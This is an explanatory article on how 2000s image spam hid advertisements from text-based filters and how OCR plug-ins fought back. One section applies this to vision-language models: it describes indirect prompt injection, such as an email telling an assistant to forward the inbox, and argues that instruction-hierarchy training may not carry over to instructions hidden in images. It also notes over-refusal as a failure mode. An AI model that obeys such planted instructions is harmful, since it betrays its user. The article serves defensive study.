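# Image spam and the hiding of messages from text-based filters

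## What a filter reads and what the recipient reads

Image spam is unsolicited e-mail that carries its message in a picture instead of typed text. It became common in the mid-2000s, when many mail filters relied on an e-mail's words to decide whether to deliver it. The recipient saw an advertisement, while the filter checked the typed text, which contained a few irrelevant sentences or nothing.

Image spam is an example of modality shifting, which means moving a message into a form that the recipient can read but the defence does not. Attackers now try this on language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, by putting instructions for the model into images, audio, documents or encoded text. One of the main defences is to train the model to rank instructions by their source, but most of that training has used typed text, and the ranking may not hold when the instruction arrives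 in a picture.

### From words to a probability

A mail filter of the period consisted of several separate checks. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, list the usual ones: comparing the sender's address with lists of blocked and approved senders, searching the message header for anomalies, comparing the message with fingerprints of known spam (short codes computed from a file so that later copies can be recognised), and analysing the text in the subject line and body. Some filters ran all the checks at once and combined the results. Others started with the checks that needed the least computation and ran the more demanding ones only if the answer was still unclear.

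Image spam targeted the filter's text analysis. The first step, tokenisation, extracted the message's plain text and split it into words. The software then usually removed punctuation and very common words, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and recorded which ones occurred or how often. Researchers call this record a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. A program called a text classifier then used it to label the message as spam or legitimate.

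The standard classifier was naive Bayes. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, were among the first to apply it to spam. The user supplies a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, and the program counts how often each word turns up in each. For a new message it starts from the prior odds, meaning the ratio of spam to legitimate mail before anyone looks at the contents, and multiplies by one number per word:

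odds of spam = prior odds × LR(word 1) × LR(word 2) × …

LR(word) is the likelihood ratio, the share of spam messages that contain the word divided by the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A ratio above 1 counts towards spam and a ratio below 1 counts against. The method is "naive" because it multiplies these ratios, which is correct only if words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. In practice, words from the same sales pitch tend to appear together, so the program counts much the same evidence several times and its probabilities come out too extreme. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the probabilities were accurate but found the classifier useful anyway.

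*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) brought the method to programmers at large. Graham counted words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, gave each word a spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and scored a new message from the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from 0.5. He classed anything above 0.9 as spam. In one message he prints, "madam" and "promotion" (0.99 each) raise the score, "shortest" and "mandatory" (about 0.05 each) lower it, and the fifteen words together give 0.9027. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. The filter was trained and tested on his own mail, which is the favourable case, though he also thought each person's filter should be trained on that person's mail.

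### Why a filter lets doubtful mail through

Users mind a false positive, a legitimate message wrongly marked as spam, far more than spam that gets through. Deleting a spam takes a second and a keystroke, but losing a job offer may matter a good deal, and the recipient may never learn of it. Graham estimated that false positives are about ten times as bad. He also noticed that they do more harm as filters improve, because people stop checking the spam folder.

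Sahami and colleagues marked a message as junk only when its computed probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues gave a formula for the threshold. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam through, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ. They proposed a λ of 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks, and 9 for one that returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address. A value of 1 would do if the recipient doesn't mind putting the sender to that trouble.

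Their test mail consisted of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With λ at 1, their best configuration caught about 83% of the spam, and 99.5% of what it blocked was spam. With λ at 999, they could catch only about 63% without blocking legitimate mail. They judged the filter unsafe at that setting, where losing one legitimate message counts as 999 errors, more than letting through all 481 spams. Early users seem to have reached a similar view. Graham writes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the more effective of two Bayesian filters that researchers presented in 1998 caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, and he thought this was why hardly anyone had adopted the idea.

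A cautious filter delivers a message unless it finds strong evidence that the message is spam. A spammer can therefore get a message through by removing that evidence, without having to make the message look innocent.

### SpamAssassin's points

SpamAssassin, one of the most widely used open-source filters, combined the classifier with hundreds of hand-written rules. *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. Each rule checks for one property of a message, such as a phrase in the body or a sign of forgery in the header, and carries a score. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of the rules that match. According to its documentation, a message counts as spam when the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default.

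Scores can be negative, so some properties count in a message's favor. A program set most of the scores. According to the notes in the SpamAssassin score file, the developers ran the rules over mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages, then used a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm, to find the scores that gave the fewest errors. They aimed for about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold. In the manual, they still call the default of 5 "quite aggressive" and suggest 8 or 10 for an internet service provider.

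The naive Bayes classifier was one of the rules that contributed to this sum. According to a guide from the publisher Packt, SpamAssassin sorted the classifier's probability into bands and gave each band a fixed number of points, close to zero for anything up to 60% and rising after that. Spam could therefore still get through when the classifier was almost certain about it. A user complained about one such message on the openSUSE mailing list, in a post titled *SpammAssassin in 9.3 lets spam pass trhough*. The classifier had put the message in its top band, 99% or more, for 4.07 points. Rules about its formatting and its ratio of images to text added about 1.36, and a rule for mail that had passed only through trusted servers subtracted 2.87. The total was about 2.6, and the message went to the inbox.

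This filtering hardly covered pictures. The SpamAssassin manual defines the "body" that most content rules search as the textual parts of the message, with everything else stripped out. A separate type of rule could search the complete raw message, attachments included, but it could not find the words shown in a picture, because the file stores them as colours rather than text.

### The same words in a picture

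An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose three incoming messages in five are spam, so that the prior odds are 3 to 2. (Biggio and colleagues trained SpamAssassin's classifier on this mix because estimates of real traffic were close to it.) A message arrives with three telling words, which are 20, 10 and 8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds become

3/2 × 20 × 10 × 8 = 2,400 to 1,

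or a probability of about 99.96%. That clears even the strictest threshold Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered, 999.

Now the spammer puts the same three words in a picture and attaches it to an otherwise empty message. The recipient reads the same words as before, but the classifier has no words to multiply by, so the odds stay at 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Odds of 1.5 are below the thresholds of 9 and 999. They exceed a threshold of 1, but because every message starts at 3 to 2, a filter set there would block all mail without usable evidence, including a colleague's holiday photograph. In SpamAssassin's bands, a probability of 60% adds almost no points.

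The example simplifies a little. In the version of naive Bayes that Androutsopoulos and colleagues used, the absence of a typical spam word also counts as evidence, so an empty message would have odds of spam slightly below 3 to 2. Spammers also seldom left the body empty. Fumera and colleagues found that they filled it with unrelated prose or random words to mislead the classifier. If two of those words are five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to 3/2 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 3 to 50, and the classifier gives the message a 94% chance of being legitimate.

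A message has at least two representations, one that the filter judges (here the typed words) and one that the recipient acts on (here what appears on the screen). Usually the two agree closely enough that the filter can judge the message by its words. In modality shifting, the sender removes the message from the representation that the filter uses but keeps it in the one that the recipient uses. This takes the sender very little effort as long as the recipient's software presents the second representation, and most mail programs of the time displayed attached images automatically.

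Image spam shows the recipient a message without putting its words in the text that the filter reads, which Graham had not allowed for. He argued that spammers could get round any other barrier but "have to deliver their message", so software that recognised the message would leave them no way out. His argument does hold against the older trick of misspelling suspicious words, because a misspelling stays in the text, and the classifier soon learns that it occurs almost nowhere except in spam.

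Rules that examine the attachment itself, the forged header or the address of the sending machine still apply to image spam. An attachment can mislead a filter trained on older mail, however. Sahami and colleagues included a feature for attached documents in their 1998 classifier because most junk mail then had none. A filter trained on that mail would probably have treated a spammer's picture as evidence that the message was legitimate.

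The direct solution is to let the filter read the text in the image as well. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictures of text into typed text. Fumera and colleagues proposed running it on attached images and passing the output to the ordinary classifier, because they considered text in a picture only a different "coding" of the same message. If the OCR reads all three words in the example correctly, the odds return to 2,400 to 1.

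### When the recipient is a language model

E-mail filters were programs that screened messages for human recipients. A language model that reads mail or web pages on someone's behalf is also a recipient, and it can act on what it reads. Many of these systems are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, so a sentence in a picture can reach them much as it reaches a human reader.

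Attackers have accordingly turned to prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that a model processes in order to redirect it from its user's task. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an e-mail assistant whose user asks it to read out the latest message. The message includes an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the assistant does it. Wallace and colleagues class this as indirect injection because the instruction came from a third party. In direct injection, the user of an application types the hostile instruction.

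Wallace and colleagues trace the weakness to a lack of privilege levels. An application sends the model a system message from the developer, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as a search engine. Markers separate these parts, but the models of the time often treated instructions as equally important regardless of which part they came from. Wallace and colleagues compare this to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. They propose training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message overrides the user's message, and both override third-party content, when instructions conflict.

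OpenAI later put a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule precisely. Begin with the set of all possible responses, B₀. Take the roles in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the responses that role i would accept. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user wants the content in Spanish, the model should produce JSON with the content in Spanish. If a web page then includes an instruction to write plain prose, the model can't follow all three instructions and should ignore the one from the page.

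Read literally, the rule doesn't block some prompt injections. If a web page asks the model to add a link to some product, the request contradicts nothing the user said, so the rule would allow it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their training data by treating every instruction that appears during browsing or tool use as one to ignore.

### How training rewards the right choice

Wallace and colleagues train a model differently depending on whether a lower-ranked instruction agrees with the higher one. When the two agree, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, place the parts at different levels, and train the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. When the two conflict, they train the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower instruction. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write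 injections, rewarding it when it confused the first. They then put the injections into search results and trained the first model to give the original answer from before the injections were added.

After fine-tuning on this material, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training data. The second figure matters more for modality shifting because it is evidence that the model learned more than a list of known attacks, although all of those attacks were typed text.

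Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses, receives a grade for each, and shifts towards the ones that scored well. Each task has a simple instruction at a higher level, such as to keep a PIN secret or include a certain word, and an empty slot at a lower level. An attacking model fills the slot with a text, tests whether it makes the model in training break the higher-level instruction, and revises it until the budget runs out. A short Python program grades only whether the response satisfies the higher-level instruction, so the attacker can write anything without making the grade ambiguous.

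A model can earn this kind of reward by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". It would never leak a password, but it would be useless to someone who asks about one that isn't secret. This over-refusal is the counterpart of a false positive. Wallace and colleagues saw some of it on two of their tests, which used harmless requests that resemble attacks. Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the request only looks forbidden and refusing earns no reward.

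With this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The result against human testers is a better guide to how the model would handle a determined attacker, and roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. Graders preferred the model's ordinary chat answers slightly less often after the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations of higher-level instructions more heavily.

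### A learned preference is not a filter

A spam filter is a separate program that classifies each message before the recipient sees it. An administrator can change the filter's threshold, add a rule or replace the filter without requiring anything of the recipient. If the filter blocks a message, the recipient's gullibility doesn't matter.

With the instruction hierarchy, the model reads the hostile instruction along with everything else, but training has made it less likely to comply. No program inspects the web page first, and there is no score for an administrator to adjust. Wallace and colleagues therefore call their method complementary to safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve an action. They list spam classifiers for phishing among the wider internet's existing protections.

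A text filter misses a message in a picture because it never reads the words. In a vision-language model, the same part reads the instruction and has to resist it. If the model can't make out the text, the attack fails. Otherwise, the defence has at least had access to the same words as the recipient, and in that respect the model is better placed than SpamAssassin was. It is still uncertain whether a preference learned from typed conflicts also governs instructions in images or sound. A model could read the picture perfectly and still fail to treat its contents as low-ranking text.

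Wallace and colleagues wrote that their work covered text inputs, and that they hoped to study whether the training carried over to images and audio and how to produce training data for those forms. In an appendix, they report a baseline in which they described the hierarchy to an untrained model in its system message. That description ranked instructions in images or audio below the user but above text from tools. The rest of the hierarchy ranks instructions by source, but this level ranks them by form, so an instruction in a picture on a hostile web page would have more authority than the same words typed on the page. The trained model did much better than the baseline on text. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) train models on conflicts that involve images, and they describe the earlier work as treating the hierarchy as a text-only problem.

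## How spammers turned text into pictures, 2003 to 2007

Spammers sent advertisements as pictures for about three years before the practice became common. Virus Bulletin's *The Spammers' Compendium* is a good record of how they did it. The programmer John Graham-Cumming started this catalogue of spam tricks in January 2003. He had written POPFile, a mail classifier based on naive Bayes, and read a lot of spam to improve it. He collected tricks from his spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam) and from volunteers, and had catalogued 55 by August 2006.

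Spammers who used pictures wanted to keep the words away from the text classifier, stop OCR software from recovering them, and make every copy different so that it would not match the fingerprint of an earlier one. *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) proposes a naming scheme that sorts tricks by purpose. It has one category for keeping a filter from splitting a message into words and another, "hash busting", for defeating fingerprints. It has no separate category for defeating OCR, although that takes more work because the spammer has to distort the picture or break it up.

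### From linked pictures to attached ones

The first entry in *The Spammer's Compendium*, a talk at the 2003 MIT Spam Conference (Graham-Cumming, 2003), is "The Big Picture". The example message is a few lines of HTML, the language of web pages, with no words for the recipient to read. The HTML makes the mail program fetch two pictures from a web server, and open a web page if the recipient clicks on one of them.

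Spammers linked to remote pictures to get past text classifiers, but the HTML had to include the server's address. POPFile treated domain names as words, so it could learn that a particular address turned up only in spam. The method also depended on the mail program fetching the picture. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* that Mozilla Thunderbird and a new version of Outlook Express began to block remote pictures by default. Spammers responded by attaching the picture to the message, which got around the blocking and also removed the picture's web address from the text.

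Spammers then changed little until 2006. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Kaspersky Security Bulletin 2006*, some had experimented in 2003 and 2004 with pictures that varied from copy to copy, but generating them all took too many resources. In 2005 they relied mainly on speed, trying to finish a mailing before filters could adapt to it. By 2006 most filters reacted faster, and spammers went back to making each message different.

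### Letters and fragments

In January 2006 Graham-Cumming added "The Small Picture", in which the spammer types most of the advertisement but replaces a letter here and there with a tiny picture of that letter. In one of his examples the "m" in "Ambien" and the "e" in "Levitra" are pictures. The recipient sees ordinary drug names, while the text classifier receives only pieces of them, such as "A" and "bien". OCR helps little if it reads each attachment separately, because each holds a single letter.

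By November spammers were using the same method to hide web addresses. *Yet more spammer image optimization; this time it's pretty* (2006), from Graham-Cumming's blog, describes "ransom note" spam, in which pictures of letters spell out an address and the message explains how to type it in. Because the address did not appear as text, filters could not check it against a blacklist.

In "Chop GUI", also from January 2006, the spammer started with a complete picture of the advertisement, cut it into rectangles and attached the pieces separately. The HTML put them back together on the recipient's screen with no visible joins. Some of the cuts ran through the middle of a line of text, so one file held the top halves of the letters and another the bottom halves. OCR software can do little with either. If the spammer also chose new random cuts for each message, the pieces would not match any fingerprint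 on file. Graham-Cumming listed Chop GUI under both word-splitting and hash busting.

### Lines, speckles and tilted text

Developers announced OCR plug-ins for SpamAssassin early in 2006. Around the same time, spammers began drawing random lines across their text and scattering dots over the background. People usually ignore these marks, but OCR software has to separate each character from its surroundings before it can identify it. A line that touches two letters can join them into a shape that resembles neither, and stray dots can look like parts of letters.

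By the summer of 2006, some spammers were obscuring the text in their pictures. Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, mentions reports in August of a light "snow" of dots behind the text. The developers of FuzzyOcr, a SpamAssassin plug-in, were already removing small specks from a picture before reading it. Fumera and colleagues, in a paper published that December, wrote that spammers were not yet obscuring text, which suggests that obfuscation was rare in the mail they had collected. Edge also noticed that the newest pictures avoided SpamAssassin's existing rules for image spam, and took this as a sign that spammers were testing messages on SpamAssassin before sending them. This was easy, because anyone could download the program for free.

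Some spammers tried ornate fonts that OCR could not recognise, but recipients could hardly read them either, and the tactic soon died out. A more successful version, from November 2006, used plain letters shifted slightly up or down and left or right, on a background of random coloured polygons. By February 2007 spammers were rotating the whole picture. *Image spammers doing the twist* (2007), another post on Graham-Cumming's blog, shows samples with a different angle in each message and speckles on top. Spammers had also cut some of the pictures into slices.

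### Animation

A GIF, a common picture format, can contain several frames that the mail program shows in turn, each for a set time. Spammers began to use this in August 2006, probably to get past OCR. Virus Bulletin's *Animated Noise* (2006) describes a file that begins with very short frames of random noise and ends with a lasting frame containing the advertisement. A filter that examines only the first frame finds no text. In Graham-Cumming's sample, each decoy frame lasted a tenth of a second. Another spammer used the decoys to flash the word "BUY" for a hundredth of a second and showed the advertisement for 17 seconds.

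Because the recipient needs time to read the message, a filter could look past decoy frames for the one displayed longest. Spammers therefore stopped putting the message in a single frame. Virus Bulletin's *Strip Mining* (October 2006) describes an advertisement cut into 17 horizontal strips, each in its own frame with a transparent background that leaves the other strips visible. The complete picture appears only when the last strip has loaded. The spammer also added a couple of frames after a delay of eight minutes. Hardly anyone would see these, but they could mislead a filter that used timing to identify the real picture.

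By November spammers were dividing the text into single pixels instead of strips. They split its black pixels at random between two frames, so that neither frame was legible on its own to a person or a program. According to Virus Bulletin (2006), the first frame appeared for a hundredth of a second before the second covered it. Transparent gaps in the second frame let the first show through, and the combined text stayed on screen for 100 seconds.

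The developers of a SpamAssassin OCR plug-in soon reported that they could merge the frames and read the result. Animation hides text only from a filter that doesn't assemble the frames as the recipient's mail program does. Distorted letters are harder to deal with because they remain distorted after the frames are merged. Kaspersky Lab saw animated spam peak in September and October 2006 and drop sharply from late November, while pictures with varied fonts and backgrounds kept developing until the end of the year.

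### A different file for every recipient

Fingerprints work well against a spammer who sends the same picture to a million people. But an ordinary fingerprint is a code that changes completely when a single pixel changes, so the spammer can defeat it with changes too small for the recipient to notice.

The spammer has a large numerical advantage. If the spamming program adds a strip of 40 pixels to the bottom of the picture and makes each one black or white at random, it can produce 2⁴⁰ different files, or about 1.1 trillion, all carrying the same advertisement.

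*SpamThru Trojan Analysis* (Stewart, 2006) shows how one group of spammers automated image spam. SpamThru was a malicious program that infected home computers and used them to send spam. Each infected machine downloaded a template with the advertisement, some random phrases, invented sender names and several hundred addresses. For every message, SpamThru changed the picture's width and height and added a block of random pixels at the bottom. Stewart later examined files from the group's control server and counted about 73,000 infected machines. If each took five seconds per message, they could in theory send a billion messages a day. Even at that rate, a random 40-pixel strip would not run out of new versions for about three years.

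This arrangement also removed the burden that had held spammers back in 2003 and 2004, since the victims' computers did the work. Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006) quotes a researcher at the security company CipherTrust who credited new software, sold on underground markets, that could randomise images fast enough to send millions an hour. Zeller (2006), in *The Fight Against V1@gra (and Other Spam)*, called the switch to pictures "in some ways" desperate, because spammers used more bandwidth to send fewer, bulkier messages. But five months later, Thomas and Samosseiko (2006), in *The Game Goes On*, wrote that bandwidth was no longer a limitation. The growth of image spam over those months suggests they were right.

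Messages that combined varied pictures with harmless text were hard to deal with for people who relied on a text classifier. In *Spam in Images*, Arndt (2006) asked the SpamBayes filter's mailing list for help after a month of receiving many copies of the same basic picture, no two of them identical. *Spam is back, and worse than ever* (Sullivan, 2007) reported that the typed part of such messages was often harmless "word salad" from news headlines or novels such as *David Copperfield*.

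Some spammers also added noise to the picture itself. *The medium or the message?* (Cosoi, 2006) lists seven ways of doing this, one of which is to include a well-known company's logo. A filter that learns from such a picture may start to treat the logo as a sign of spam and block the company's real mail.

### How much spam came as pictures

Most estimates of the growth came from companies that sold spam filters, and they differ. IronPort, an e-mail security company, supplied many of the figures in the press. In a statement quoted in Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm*, IronPort put image spam at less than 1% of all spam in June 2005 and more than 12% in June 2006. Graham-Cumming cites IronPort statistics that give 16% for June 2006, and UPI's *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006), from late July, reports the company's figure as 21%. Total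 spam also grew, from 30 billion to 55 billion messages a day by IronPort's estimate. Image spam would therefore have grown from at most 300 million messages a day to more than 5 billion.

Fumera and colleagues, who had no product to sell, measured the share of spam with images attached. It was 4% in about 21,000 spam messages that they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and 25% in those they received between April and August 2006. In SpamArchive, a public collection of spam donated by users, the share rose from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006.

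These counts agree fairly well for mid-2006, when all of them fall between 12% and 25%. They differ much more on the starting point, which is why IronPort's growth looks so much steeper. Part of the difference may come from what each one counted. Fumera and colleagues included any spam with an attached image, even if the sales pitch was in typed text.

The share kept rising through the autumn. IronPort reported 25% for October, according to the Mail & Guardian, and 25–45% towards the end of the year, according to Stone's *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself*. It also varied widely by day. At an October meeting on image spam, a representative of a large anti-spam provider said that 20–40% was typical but that some days reached 95%.

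Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images* reported that Symantec, another security company, had measured image spam at more than 45% of all spam around 16 December and 35% later that month. The share peaked in January 2007, but Symantec gave two figures for the peak. Its report at the time, as summarised by Exchangepedia (2007), gave a high of 45% and a fall to 30% by the end of the month. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), published that July, put the peak at nearly 52%. On either figure, image spam made up about half of all spam only briefly.

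### Why so many of the pictures sold shares

Most image spam promoted cheap stocks in obscure companies, though some advertised pills, university degrees and other things. IronPort reported this in July 2006, and Sullivan found the same six months later, when about a third of all spam was stock spam. Kaspersky Lab, which monitored mail on the Russian internet, found a lower proportion, about 9% of all spam in September 2006.

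Shares suited the format because the recipient could buy them without contacting the spammer. Someone who wanted to buy pills had to reach the seller, usually through a web address, and filters could block known addresses. Thomas and Samosseiko, who worked for the security company Sophos, reported that its list of such addresses blocked up to 90% of spam. Spammers tried to keep ahead of the list by using new addresses, and Sophos once found a domain in spam two minutes after its registration.

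An advertisement in a picture usually still has to give the recipient a web address. If the picture is clickable, the filter can read the address in the HTML. If the address appears only inside the picture, the recipient has to type it, and many won't bother. A stock tip avoids this problem because it needs only the company's name or ticker symbol, the letters that identify a share on the market. The recipient buys through an ordinary broker and never contacts the spammer. Frieder and Zittrain (2007) add in *Spam Works* that this lack of contact makes the sender harder to trace and punish.

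The scheme is known as pump and dump. The spammer buys shares that few people trade, so a small number of extra buyers can move the price. He then sends out the tip and sells his shares to the people who act on it. When he stops sending it, people stop buying and the price drops.

Frieder and Zittrain measured the effect by matching spam from January 2004 to July 2005 with trading records for more than 500 stocks. A stock in their sample had a 4% chance of being the most actively traded of the group on a day without spam and a 70% chance on a day with it. For stocks with above-average levels of spam, someone who bought the day before the mailing and sold on its heaviest day would have gained 4.29% on average. Someone who bought on the heaviest day and sold two days after the spam ended would have lost close to 5.5%. Both figures exclude trading costs. On $50,000 of shares, the spammer's gain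 would be about $2,100, which is small for one stock but could be worthwhile for a group that repeated the scheme with many.

Frieder and Zittrain could not see who owned the shares, so they inferred the spammer's profit from prices. They collected only typed spam, and remark that pictures had since become common, presumably to get past filters. Their results are good evidence that stock spam moved the market, but do not show how much pictures added to the effect. The SpamThru files are more direct evidence of the motive. Stewart found that the group had broken into smaller investment news sites, apparently to get the addresses of people likely to buy shares, and he thought stock spam was one of its main purposes.

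### When the disguise gives the spam away

Graham-Cumming saw a "great danger" for spammers in these tricks, because a filter could look for the obfuscation itself. Legitimate senders rarely cut a picture into random rectangles or hide it between frames of noise, so a filter that detects these techniques can block the message without extracting its text.

Spammers had already faced this problem with misspelled words. Thomas and Samosseiko note that disguised drug names full of slashes and asterisks had become less common because filters recognised them, and also because they were hard to read and made the message look less trustworthy.

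The need to attract buyers also limited how much spammers could obscure their pictures. FuzzyOcr's developer, commenting on Edge's article, pointed out that the pictures were still advertisements and that more obfuscation made them less appealing. Kaspersky Lab thought some spammers had passed that limit by the end of 2006, when their text had become difficult for recipients to read.

This limit applies mainly to tricks against OCR, which have to alter the letters or their surroundings enough to confuse software. Spammers could defeat simple fingerprints with almost no loss of legibility, and a filter could hardly treat a few stray pixels as proof of spam.

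Specialists disagreed about whether filters were keeping up with image spam. Graham-Cumming wrote in November 2006 that current filtering techniques were working. A month later Cosoi, who worked for the security company BitDefender, called many current products "almost ineffective" against image spam. IronPort had said that summer that 78% of it got through older filters. Both companies had newer products to sell. Graham-Cumming relied on what vendors told him about their latest methods, so he was probably describing filters that already examined pictures, while many users still had filters that did not.

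## Filtering image spam by reading its text

SpamAssassin's users had discussed running OCR on pictures since 2002, according to Graham-Cumming, but working plug-ins appeared only in 2006. *Image validator/OCR SA plugin* (Lindquist, 2006) quotes a developer who announced one in April 2006 and already expected spammers to switch to pictures that were harder to read.

### From an attachment to a list of words

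An OCR filter has to find and decode a picture before reading its text. Every attachment has a label giving its file type, and some spammers gave a false label or damaged the file on purpose. Maarten de Boer, who wrote the original OCR plug-in for SpamAssassin, had to change his conversion program after receiving JPEG pictures labelled as GIFs. FuzzyOcr, which Christian Holler developed from de Boer's plug-in, instead identified the picture format from the file's opening bytes, which differ between formats. It also ran GIFs through a repair program. Later versions treated these tricks as evidence of spam. In the configuration file that the Linux distribution Debian supplied with the plug-in, a false label adds 1.5 points by default and a corrupted GIF adds 2.5. A GIF beyond repair adds 5, which is enough to reach SpamAssassin's default spam threshold.

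If the spammer cuts up the picture, the filter also has to put it back together. *Several new tokenizing gimmicks checked in* (2006), a post by the SpamBayes developer "skip", describes joining the pieces from left to right before reading them. Eight days later he had to write something more elaborate because spammers were cutting in other directions too.

The software then separates the text from the background. The simplest way is to choose a brightness level and treat every darker pixel as ink. This works for black letters on white paper but not when the letters and the background cover the same range of brightness. From version 2.3, FuzzyOcr could prepare one picture in several ways and read each result.

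Pictures in mail were also small, with far fewer pixels per letter than the scanned pages that OCR programs are mostly meant for. In *Latest CVS update, Ocrad for Windows* (2006), the same SpamBayes developer reports that doubling each picture's size before reading it reduced the spam his filter missed from 56 messages to 49, without any false positives. Tripling the size caught a little more spam but did slightly worse on legitimate mail.

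In the last step, the software groups the ink into characters and compares each one with stored shapes. A common measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, where a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong.

Free OCR programs differed a lot in quality. Hammond (2007), in *date for new release to handle image spam?*, compares two of them, ocrad and gocr, on a fairly clean stock advertisement. Ocrad read the headline as "COULD THl_ BE THE NEXT IBM_" and turned most of the rest into fragments and underscores, while gocr recovered nearly all of the text. SpamAssassin's plug-ins generally used gocr.

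### Searching for keywords

De Boer's plug-in searched the recovered text for eight words: "company", "money", "stock", "million", "thousand", "buy", "price" and "don't". He had chosen them to match some spam he was receiving in quantity. If the plug-in found at least two matches, it added 3 points to the message's score. That is below the threshold of 5, so the picture alone could not get a message classified as spam.

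A keyword had to match exactly, apart from capital letters, so a single misread character would hide it. FuzzyOcr accepted approximate matches. It calculated the edit distance, which is the number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the recovered text into the keyword, and divided this by the keyword's length. Any result below 0.3 counted as a match. In an example from SpamAssassin's documentation, gocr reads "INVESTORS" in a picture as "IN\lESTORS". FuzzyOcr deletes the backslash and compares the rest with its keyword "investor". One letter in eight is wrong, which gives 0.125, so the word matches.

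Under this rule, a six-letter keyword can contain one error (1/6, or about 0.17) but not two (2/6, or about 0.33). An eight-letter keyword can contain two, and "buy" can't contain any.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the tolerance helps. Suppose the software reads each character correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and that its only errors are wrong letters. A six-letter keyword then comes through intact with probability p⁶, and with at most one error with probability

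p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p).

Suppose the text-recognition software has a 0.9 probability of reading each character correctly, independently of the others. The filter then finds a six-letter keyword 53% of the time if it requires an exact match and 89% of the time if it allows one wrong character. If the probability falls to 0.6, it finds the keyword 5% of the time with exact matching and 23% with one error allowed.

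A 23% chance of finding each keyword can be enough, because an advertisement usually contains several keywords and the filter needs only two. With ten six-letter keywords and p at 0.6, exact matching finds at least two of them about 8% of the time, while matching with one error allowed does so about 72% of the time. In practice errors are not independent, since a line drawn across one word spoils several of its letters without affecting the next word. For a given share of misread characters, more words are therefore probably read correctly than the calculation suggests.

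The tolerance also creates false matches. At a limit of 0.3, "stick" counts as "stock" and "grade" as "trade". FuzzyOcr also accepted keywords inside longer words, so "specialist" matched "cialis", a drug name on its list. Version 2.0, whose source code Apache SpamAssassin published on its wiki, gives 4 points for two matches and 1 for each further match. Its default list includes "company", "service", "price" and "legal". A picture of an ordinary invoice with three of these words would therefore get 5 points and reach the spam threshold without any other evidence.

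Holler acknowledged part of this problem in a comment on Edge's article, writing that screenshots could cause false positives but that most pictures in legitimate mail were far from being flagged as spam. Later versions let administrators set a separate tolerance for each keyword. They also left PDF scanning off by default, with a warning that it might classify important documents as spam.

### Passing the words to a classifier

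BayesOCR, another SpamAssassin plug-in, gave the recovered text to the naive Bayes classifier. This removed the need for a keyword list and let words typical of legitimate mail count in the message's favour. But it was unclear how well a statistical classifier would work on text full of reading errors.

Some developers thought OCR errors might even help filters. The SpamBayes developer found ocrad's output "miserable" to read but useful to the classifier. If the software regularly misreads "investor" as "INVESToR", the misreading becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, since hardly anyone would type it. A commenter on Edge's article made this argument, and Lindquist had made a similar one in April.

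Holler disagreed, replying that gocr's mistakes varied with the colour, font and size of the text, so the classifier would collect a lot of junk that never appeared again.

Who was right probably depended on how the spammer varied the pictures. The random pixels that SpamThru put below its advertisements changed the file but not the letters, so the software would have made much the same mistakes in every copy. Random backgrounds and angles change how the software reads the letters, so few mistakes recur. Hammond's experience suggests that legibility, at least, was not decisive. He changed SpamBayes to use gocr, hoping to catch more image spam, and noticed no reduction, although he did not measure it.

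A classifier also needs suitable training. In *New Plugin TesseractOcr* (2019), Mertz proposed adding the recovered text to the message body so that all of SpamAssassin's usual rules would apply to it. Another developer tried the plug-in on a German get-rich-quick message that the classifier already put in its top spam band. Adding the picture's text moved the message to a lower band and reduced its total score. He fixed this by retraining the classifier on mail that included text from pictures.

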